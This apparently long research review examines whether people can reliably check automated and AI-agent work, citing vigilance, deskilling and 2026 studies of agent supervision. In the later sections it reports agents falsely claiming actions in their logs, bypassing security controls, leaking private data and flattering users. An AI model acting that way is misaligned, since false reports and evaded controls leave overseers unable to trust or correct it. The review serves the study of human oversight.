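Sharing a check does not always make people work less hard. In Cymek's own experiments, people searched pictures resembling mammograms for the letter E among visual noise and misleading Fs. Only a tenth of the pictures contained an E. In the first experiment, partners did not see each other's marks. They worked as hard as people on their own, and pairs found 71% of the Es, compared with 40% for a person alone.

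In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that Cymek had scripted to look like the work of a highly reliable first inspector. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each picture, while real first inspectors spent 8.9. But second inspectors were not significantly quicker than people working alone, who took 7.6 seconds, and they found about as many targets as those people did once the marks stopped. First and second inspectors together still did much better than one person.

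In an earlier experiment, where people had other tasks to do at the same time, second checkers who could see the first checker's results put in much less effort. Busy people may have more reason to rely on a colleague. Together, the studies suggest that a second checker is usually worth having, and that it is safer for the second checker to reach a verdict before seeing the first's. For a person checking an AI agent's work, that would mean reading the agent's report that all its tests passed only after checking.

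### A better machine and a worse checker

Whether this cancels out the benefit of a better machine depends on how far the checker's catch rate falls. Suppose a machine produces 10,000 outputs and makes a serious mistake in 5% of them. The checker catches 90% of the 500 mistakes and misses 50. The firm then buys a better machine that makes serious mistakes in only 1% of outputs, but the checker now catches only 40% of them. Of the 100 mistakes, 60 are missed, which is more than before, even though the new machine errs a fifth as often. If the catch rate had fallen only to 60%, 40 mistakes would be missed, and the firm would be better off than with the old machine.

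| | Mistakes made | Mistakes caught | Mistakes left | Outputs read per mistake caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine, *c* = 90% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 22 |
| Better machine, *c* = 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 250 |
| Better machine, *c* = 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 167 |

A better machine gives worse final results only if the share of mistakes the checker misses rises by a larger factor than the machine's error rate falls. Here the error rate falls by a factor of five, so the checker would have to go from missing 10% of mistakes to missing more than 50%.

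The baggage experiment gives some idea of how likely that is. When targets became 50 times rarer, people missed only four times as large a share of them. If they had missed 10% at first, they would have missed 50 of the 500 targets in 1,000 bags. At the lower rate, the same number of bags would have held 10 targets, and people would have missed 40% of them, or four. So people caught a much smaller share of the targets when they were rare, but missed far fewer in total.

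This suggests that a firm is more likely to end up with 40 mistakes than with 60 if rarity is the only thing that changes. But the checker may also come to trust the new machine and check less carefully, and the machine may have stopped making the obvious mistakes, leaving ones that are harder to see. To know which row of the table it is in, a firm has to measure the catch rate again after every change of machine.

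The last column of the table shows how many outputs the checker reads for each mistake she finds. The number was about 22 with the old machine and may be 250 with the better one, and she gets no sign when she misses a mistake. The firm pays for the same amount of reading but gets far fewer corrections.

### Documents stay on the page

The obvious objection is that someone who loses concentration while reading a contract can reread the page, whereas a participant who looked away from Mackworth's pointer at the wrong moment had no second chance. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction between classic vigilance tasks and medical screening, where the image remains until the expert moves on.

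The evidence supports the objection, at least about the decline over time. The psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the early research in 1971 and concluded that detection does not fall during a watch if the signals stay in view. Cymek's participants worked for about an hour with pictures that also stayed in view. In the first experiment, the share of targets they found did not fall significantly during the session. In the second, people working without another inspector's marks found somewhat fewer targets in the last quarter than their average. Mackworth's clock test is therefore not a good basis for claiming that document reviewers get much worse after half an hour.

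The objection is weaker against the experiments on rare targets. Those pictures also stayed in view, and people still missed targets more often when they were rare. The radiologists were professionals doing their normal jobs. But the searchers all knew what they were looking for, such as a tumour or a letter E, while a contract reviewer may be looking for a wrong assumption that nobody has described. That probably makes the reviewer's task harder, though a contract's meaning may hold attention better than visual noise does.

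The vigilance decrement also varies widely in size between tasks. In the 1995 analysis, the average loss of sensitivity ranged from none to large, depending on how fast the items came, whether people had to compare each one with a remembered standard, and whether the items were symbols or plain sights and sounds. The category with no loss contained only one experimental condition, so it is weak evidence that any task avoids the decrement. Hemmerich and colleagues write that researchers still do not understand well what determines how large the decrement is and how quickly it sets in. Shalev's conclusion that sustained performance over long periods "is beyond human capacity" is too sweeping to guide job design, because a half-hour break was enough for Mackworth's participants to recover.

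### Too little to do and too much to read

Researchers also disagree about why attention fails. Some think watching is so dull that people disengage, while others think it is so demanding that it exhausts a limited supply of attention. The follow-up driving experiment tested these explanations. Some drivers passed a stopped vehicle every two seconds and others every four. The vehicles alternated between the left and right sides of the road for some drivers and appeared on a random side for others. Drivers detected more hazards when they passed vehicles less often and when they knew where to look, so the researchers concluded that the drivers were overloaded.

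The experiment is good evidence about people who have a lot to watch, but weaker evidence about boredom, because even the slower group had to judge 15 vehicles a minute. It didn't test anything like driving on an empty motorway or reviewing one nearly perfect letter every half-hour.

A reviewer may face either problem, and what helps with one can make the other worse. Someone with too little to do may benefit from taking back part of the work. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (2019) cites a 1996 experiment in which operators who had temporarily controlled an automated system by hand later monitored it better than operators who had left it automated throughout. However, in a 1995 experiment that switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, people performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder, and the researchers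 warned that very short periods of automation disrupt performance when people have several tasks.

A reviewer who must approve 200 letters a day has the opposite problem of too much work, and an extra task would only take time from the letters. The reviewer needs fewer letters or more time for each. Knowing where a mistake is most likely to be would also help, as knowing which side of the road to watch helped the drivers. An employer can't tell from a low catch rate alone whether a reviewer has too little work or too much, but could start by looking at the number of items per hour and the time spent on each.

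## Whether a person who stops doing the work can still judge it

Rest or a lighter workload can help a reviewer who is tired or rushed, but not one who no longer knows the work well enough to recognise a mistake. A lawyer who has let an AI system draft every contract for ten years might read a liability clause closely and still miss the mistake in it. Long before AI systems could draft contracts, researchers were asking whether people lose this kind of ability.

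### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument has five steps:

1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, including stepping in when something goes wrong.
2. The operator rarely does the automated work, so the skills for it fade.
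3. A fault usually calls for unusual actions, so stepping in takes more skill than ordinary operation did.
4. The better the automation, the less often the operator steps in, and the less practice they get.
5. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

The skills in the second step are partly manual. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, while a novice overshoots in both directions. An expert who is out of practice may overshoot too, and then can't easily tell whether the fault or their own handling is causing the swings.

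Operators also need to know how to work out what has gone wrong and what to do about it. Bainbridge argued that people recall this kind of knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and acquire it only by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is not enough. She reported a concern that the operators of her day were relying on skills from their years of manual control, and that later generations would not have those skills.

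She also called checking a computer's decisions "an impossible task" when a company uses the computer because human judgement isn't good enough, since the operator then has no sound basis for overruling it. That is too pessimistic for work that is much easier to check than to do. Someone reviewing a contract also has more time than a plant operator in an emergency and doesn't need steady hands, but still needs to be able to work out what is wrong.

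Bainbridge supported her argument with few measurements. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found the same ironies in more recent cases, but published cases can't show how common a problem is.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. They tested 16 airline pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with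 different automatic systems switched off.

The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. When they flew the arrival and approach by hand, they kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude without a significant loss of accuracy. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automatic controls off.

The pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the older radio equipment, so they hadn't forgotten how it worked. Their mistakes came from losing track of where the aircraft was and what they had to do next. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant navigation error.

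In the test closest to checking, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then introduced three faults. The pilots said something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases. For two of the faults, other cockpit instruments still gave correct readings, but only about two-thirds of the pilots visibly consulted them. Three-quarters followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. A contract reviewer would make a similar mistake if they sensed that a clause was odd but didn't open the client's email to find out why.

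The study had no comparison group and no earlier scores, so it can't show how much these pilots' skills had declined. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, and the researchers suggest that following the automation closely helps maintain the skills. But mind-wandering could also cause errors during the test without any loss of skill.

Manual skills may also need more regular practice than this study implies. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience did.

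### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

Endoscopists provide a more direct test, because their job is to spot things that are easy to miss. In a colonoscopy, they use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of their performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

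Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software. The endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, when the software was on some days and off on others. The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

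Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so the detection rate can't measure what share of those patients the doctors identified. If fewer patients had adenomas in the second period, the rate would fall even if the doctors searched just as well. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't rule out other changes between the two periods.

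In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against blaming AI alone. A heavier workload might explain part of the fall. The study covered 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have had less time for each patient. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent searching, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises published criticism of the study.

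The same critics point out that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly. This objection is weak, because the number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, proportionally about as much as the detection rate. The results for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, are more reassuring, because the doctors found them at almost the same rate in both periods. But these were rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate decline.

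The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as seeing "a genuine change in behavior" that was stronger at centres with higher starting rates. Chance might explain some of that pattern, since a centre that has just had an unusually good few months will probably do worse in the next few.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial that ran from 2021 to 2025. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

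| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group had become significantly worse by the end, but for the experienced doctors, a fall to roughly 23% is still within the margin of error. The less experienced doctors had been performing colonoscopies for much longer by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

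The two studies may both be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' work without AI, the doctors were still using it on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary. The Polish doctors might, for example, have got used to searching less widely because they expected the software to point things out. If the harm is temporary, someone who stops using AI would recover, but someone who works with it every day remains in the Polish doctors' position. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the software much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

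The doctors in both studies kept performing colonoscopies throughout. A lawyer who stops drafting altogether gives up far more practice than they did, so these results may understate the effect of handing over a task completely.

Studies that ask people about their own abilities add little evidence. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and reports that they were losing the ability to verify answers, but it bases this on how confident they felt. Their confidence could have fallen because they had become worse at checking or because they had become more realistic about how well they could check.

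### Do AI agents wear down the people who oversee them?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face and Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society argue more broadly that overseeing AI agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They say that an agent asks for approval so often that the user stops reading the requests. The user also gets less practice at gathering evidence and weighing options, because the agent does both.

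They cite many studies, but the evidence is much stronger for some of their claims than for others:

| Claim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| People accept wrong suggestions from AI systems | Experiments |
| Doctors detect less without AI after using it regularly | The Polish observational study |
| People who write essays with AI have weaker brain connectivity | An early study of brain activity, which is not a measure of error-finding |
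| Developers lose touch with the code that agents write | Interviews and self-reports |
| Overseeing agents erodes the ability to oversee them | Extrapolation from the evidence above and from older research on automation |
| Careless approvals will teach agents to produce work that is easy to approve | A hypothesis about how developers train agents |

The experiments show that people judge badly while relying on an AI system, but not that they lose the ability and would judge worse without it a year later. The evidence also comes from people who use AI or automation, whereas the slogan is that overseeing causes the loss. The effect probably depends on how a person oversees, since tracing each claim in a brief back to the cited case is practice at part of a lawyer's job and clicking "approve" is not.

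Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect overseeing an agent to be harder, but it isn't evidence that people lose the ability to do it. They also cite self-reports and the brain study, neither of which measures how many mistakes people catch.

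Gan and Gan call for more empirical research, and their central claim is testable. They propose following reviewers over time, recording how much of the work each reviewer still does and repeatedly testing how well they catch errors. Comparing them with similar people who kept doing the work themselves would help show whether AI use had caused any decline.

### Newcomers who never acquire the skill

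Even if experts keep their skills, newcomers may never acquire them. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the loss of a skill someone once had. It calls this the most visible of the three harms it discusses, because performance falls below an earlier level, and says it is in principle the simplest to fix, by restoring the practice. A newcomer has no earlier performance to compare against, so an employer may not notice that a skill is missing. The solicitors who eventually replace Philip Young at Garfield Law may be in that position.

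Experiments show that AI can interfere with learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), cited by Gan and Gan, had people learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. According to *Brainrot* (2026), those who had AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding its faults, especially if they used the AI passively. A person reviewing AI-written code needs both of those skills.

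*The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17% lower on exams taken without it. The drop disappeared when a modified version gave hints instead of answers. This suggests that the harm comes from not working out the answer, and that a tool that leaves that work to the learner may be safe.

Results from medicine fit this explanation. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI detection software later had better quality measures than those who had trained without it. The software only marked possible growths, and the trainees still performed the examinations. The evidence is weak because the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

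An employer can't judge how much trainees have learned by looking at work they produced with AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people's scores while using AI overstated how well they later did alone, while the scores of people who chose not to use it understated their later performance. An OECD review, summarised in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), found that several studies reported better performance with generative AI but no advantage, and sometimes worse results, once people lost access to it.

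These experiments cover short periods of learning, while becoming a competent lawyer takes years. Trainees who do badly on a test after a few sessions may catch up, but they are less likely to if their firm now uses an AI system for the simple letters and first drafts that juniors used to learn on.

A firm may have good financial reasons to let this happen. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses an automated checker alongside its staff and decides how much to spend on keeping the staff in practice. With the best checker in their illustration, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but gains so little from human skill that it pays for no routine practice. When the checker first fails, the staff catch only 21.5%. With the least informative checker, the organisation catches 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it fails. These figures come from a model,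 not a real firm, but they suggest why the organisations that most need Bainbridge's extra training may be the least willing to pay for it.

Waiting to train people until the shortage is obvious would be too late. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, an organisation loses 10% of its skill each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To stay above its minimum in the meantime, it has to start with 37% more skill than it needs.

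### Judging without doing

Editors and managers already judge work they seldom do. Many editors have never written a novel, yet publishers rely on their opinions of novels. These examples support letting a reviewer stop doing the work only if judging is a separate skill from doing and the reviewer has some way to learn it. Editors can learn by reading many manuscripts at different stages and seeing how readers respond to the finished books. Many managers did the work themselves before they were promoted, so they show only that a skill can outlast regular practice.

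How well they can judge the work also depends on which aspect of it they are judging. A diner who can't cook can tell whether the chicken tastes good but not whether the kitchen stored it safely. The managers at Barings saw Leeson's profits but not how implausible they were. Someone who uses an AI agent may likewise be a good judge of whether a report is clear and useful but a poor judge of whether its statistics are sound.

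Another reply is that some skills last. The pilots mostly kept their hand skills, and the Norwegian endoscopists showed no significant decline after using AI. But people must have learned the skill well in the first place, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines reduce initial training. Reviewing also depends mostly on reasoning skills, which the pilots retained less well. The reply is therefore somewhat reassuring about today's experts for a limited time, but much less so about people who start their careers after AI takes over the work.

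Finally, people can practise reviewing. Someone who reads 50 AI-written contracts a week sees more than someone who drafts two, and may become very good at spotting common faults. But to improve, reviewers have to find out which mistakes they missed, and ordinary work seldom reveals this soon enough to learn from. The practice also has to include unfamiliar faults. The pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better in the simulator than those who didn't, and the researchers suggest their training may have covered only a few familiar failures.

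## How people check the work of AI agents today

Several studies from 2026 tested people supervising AI agents on work that contained mistakes the researchers already knew about. The researchers could therefore count how many mistakes people caught and compare that with how well people thought they had done.

### What a supervisor sees

Magentic-UI, from Microsoft Research, is an AI agent that operates a web browser. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had people use it for small chores, such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent first proposes a plan, which the user can edit. As it works, it displays a growing log that describes each action, next to regular screenshots of the pages it visits. It asks for permission before doing anything irreversible, such as paying,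 and finishes with an answer and a short summary of how it reached that answer.

Coding agents have tended to ask for approval more often. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, used to request it for every command and file change, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these requests with an automated check for users on several of its plans, though they can switch back.

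A supervisor therefore has up to four things to look at, and a longer task makes each of them harder to use.

| What the person sees | What they can check with it | Why a longer task makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Permission requests | Whether one action is safe | There are more requests, and each depends on more earlier steps |
| A log of steps | Where a result came from | The log becomes too long to read |
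| A summary | Whether the approach makes sense | It has to leave more out |
| The finished result | Whether it meets the request | There is more of it, and an early mistake can affect everything built on it |

In a study of Claude Code published in early 2026, Anthropic found that among the longest-running sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. If an agent takes one action every ten seconds, 45 minutes of work produces a log of 270 actions.

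### Permission requests

Users approve 97% of the permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because most of the commands agents ask to run are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are willing to refuse. But users can reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the two rates would probably differ even if people read everything with equal care.

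In one experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to work on a coding exercise. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This looks like the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous request, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been quick to approve them from the start.

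The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and none of their own code or data was at risk in the test environment. A developer whose customers' records were in danger would probably refuse more often. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a low figure, since it was arguing for its own automated check. Even if the true rate were several times higher than 13.6%, though, developers would still approve most dangerous commands.

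Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, as do Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi. Many users respond by turning off approval requests. By mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point disabled them or chosen "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with them disabled.

People can turn off approval requests and still check an agent's work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve all of the agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rises to over 40% after about 750 sessions. Over the same span, the share of steps in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to move from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That may be a better use of their attention,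 but a count of interruptions leaves out the times they should have stepped in and didn't.

### Logs and summaries

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with AI agents. In the first study, each person worked with an agent on three chores at once. Together, the person and the agent got a pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, a list of tuna recipes wrong in five of ten, and the aquarium savings wrong in ten of twelve.

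The aquarium mistakes were small and easy to overlook. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three of the six users noticed, but none of those three got the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart. The user read this and believed it, but the cart held only two. As at Barings, reading a record written by whoever did the work was a poor substitute for checking the work directly.

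Participants complained that the logs were long and repetitive, so the second study tested three ways of condensing them: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of what a correct answer needed, paired with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. People recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each format was tested on a different set of tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference.

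People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach had looked reasonable. A reasonable approach is a good sign in a plan, but it is weak evidence that the result is correct, because an agent can visit the right website and still copy the wrong price. That may be why the flowchart, which shows the approach most clearly, did worst.

The third study, with 12 new people, compared the ordinary log with a version that added the checklist and linked each item to the relevant lines and screenshots. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. The paper gives overall accuracy but not the number of wrong answers caught, so the counts in the second and third rows below are inferred from its averages.

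| | Ordinary log | Log with linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 3 min 53 s | 3 min 41 s |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 4 min 31 s | 3 min 50 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The catch rate, *c*, was 54% with both displays. The slight improvement in accuracy came entirely from people no longer rejecting right answers. The new display helped them find errors faster, but it also made them considerably more confident when they were wrong. There was no sign of an improvement in the catch rate, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a modest one.

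The green ticks on the checklist may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so requirements the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got ticks.

The conditions were in some ways favourable to the reviewers. Half the answers were wrong, and people knew their job was to judge them and could use the web freely. Many simply redid the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life, so their usual catch rate may be lower than 54%. But they were asked to spend no more than about five minutes on each answer, and some might have caught more with more time.

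### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can run automated tests on an agent's work, which should make it easier to check than an answer about aquarium tickets. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the tests pass but the code is wrong. They had 36 people, all with at least basic knowledge of Python, use a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct for two functions. Two others had mistakes that made the supplied tests fail, and the last two had silent defects, which are mistakes the tests did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

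Participants readily spotted the mistakes that made a test fail, but they fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, participants had to consider how refunds might go wrong. The researchers traced how far participants got with each defect.

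| Stage reached | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond running the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects by reading and editing the code, bringing the total to 28. Almost everyone did some extra checking, so asking only whether reviewers had checked the code would not have revealed a problem. The largest drop came at the next stage, because many of the checks were too general to expose a particular mistake. In five cases the evidence was on the screen, but the participant did not see what it meant. In four others the participant recognised the defect but failed to repair it. The formula for residual error assumes that checkers repair everything they find, so it would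 slightly underestimate the error here.

Participants' confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether they had missed a defect. When they handed over code with a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their thoroughness ratings were more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. A reviewer who feels less careful than usual may therefore have good reason to look again. Comparing ratings between people is less helpful, since those who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more.

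Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing a defect also takes time, so this doesn't show that they would have caught the rest by reading for five more minutes.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was unrelated to how many defects people fixed. This fits the view that reviewers need to know the work itself, and that practice at delegating doesn't replace that knowledge.

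After participants had done three tasks, the researchers showed them how well their solutions had done, then gave them three more. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did about as much extra checking as before, but more of it was relevant. Learning that they had been wrong may have helped, but so may practice. Seeing a visible failure seems to have had a much briefer effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. That last figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

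The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since rates ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the refund task. The exercises were also short, and participants had little reason to care about them. Human reviewers do sometimes stop dangerous code. In July 2026, a maintainer rejected malicious code during tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

### What users say about supervising agents

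Experiments like these cover a few kinds of mistake. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for others in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to pick out 4,367 in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user didn't want. The title echoes one user's complaint that babysitting an agent took several times longer than doing the work.

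The researchers sorted the complaints into 23 types. The most common, at 15% of reported failures, was an agent that kept running without making progress. In 10%, the agent reported doing something it had not done, such as updating a file. These false reports are especially bad for a checker because they make the log and the summary unreliable as well as the result. People post about what annoys or surprises them, so these percentages don't show how often agents fail in each way.

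In July and August 2026, the researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users. They read descriptions of five types of failure and rated how serious each type was and how easy it would be to notice. The types they rated most serious were generally also the ones they rated hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions, and the survey did not test whether anyone could detect the failures.

People also can't report a failure they never noticed. Only one of the 14 people asked about leaks of private information had experienced one, and only five of 17 had known an agent to bypass a security control. The real numbers could be higher, because users may not see either one happen. People can have trouble recalling failures without a prompt, too. Before reading any descriptions, only 36 of the 73 could recall a specific failure, and nobody mentioned an agent that flattered them too much. Yet 13 of the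 16 people later asked about such flattery had experienced it. A firm that relies on its staff's reports to estimate an agent's error rate, *e*, will probably underestimate it.

Users who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who had not, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to deal with it. But the survey included only people who use agents often, so anyone who gave up after a bad experience would not have taken part.

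The study shows how some users have changed their habits. One now reads the agent's changes to the code before accepting them, instead of trusting its summary. The study measured neither accuracy nor checking time, so it doesn't confirm the complaint about babysitting.

### More code and the same share undone

Studies of ordinary software development are less artificial than the experiments, but mistakes are harder to count in them. He et al. (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers whose output of proposed code changes doubled. The merge rate (the share of proposed changes that went into the product) and the revert rate (the share that developers later undid) both stayed flat.

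A flat revert rate is reassuring about obvious failures. If reviewers had started letting through many changes that broke the product at once, developers would have undone them and the rate would have risen. It is much less informative about mistakes that nobody has noticed. Leaving aside changes that developers undo for other reasons,

revert rate = share of accepted changes with a mistake × share of those that someone notices and undoes

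Suppose developers used to make 1,000 accepted changes a month. Of these, 5% contained a mistake, and someone later noticed and reverted 40% of the faulty ones. The revert rate was 2%, and 30 faulty changes stayed in the product. With twice as many changes, the revert rate could stay at 2% in at least two ways.

| | Accepted changes | With a mistake | Undone | Revert rate | Faulty changes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
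| Before | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 2% | 30 |
| After, same quality | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 2% | 60 |
| After, more mistakes and fewer noticed | 2,000 | 200 | 40 | 2% | 160 |

The last row is plausible. Developers who have less time for each change could miss more mistakes in review, and if they also know the code less well, they could take longer to notice the ones they missed. They may also fix a mistake with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and some mistakes take months to cause trouble. Even in the more favourable case, the number of faulty changes in the product doubles.

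The merge rate may have stayed flat because the work was just as good, or because reviewers kept accepting changes out of habit while giving each one less attention. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to plant known mistakes or closely re-examine a random sample of accepted changes.

### How much time supervision takes

People can misjudge whether AI saves them time. In a 2025 trial, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks allowed AI tools. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

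That result is now old, and METR's later findings suggest the opposite. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Compared with those estimates, the staff completed the tasks about 1.5 to 13 times faster. The estimates may be wrong, and people probably give an agent the tasks that suit it best. The comparison also doesn't account for mistakes left in the work, so some of the time saved may have come from skipping checks.

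Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* describes Anthropic's report on its own employees, *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, which combines internal records and surveys with 17 interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working about six times as many hours as the employees. At that ratio, someone who did nothing but check would have about ten minutes for each hour of an agent's work. Employees clearly can't follow everything their agents do, though an hour of agent time may produce little that needs reading.

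Supervision is a growing part of employees' work with AI. The share of interactive AI sessions they spent setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. These figures are shares of sessions, not working hours, and they include writing instructions as well as checking results. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reports that 20% of employees in an April 2026 survey said their job had changed from doing tasks to managing Claude agents. One engineer compared managing the agents to looking after several children who all want equal attention.

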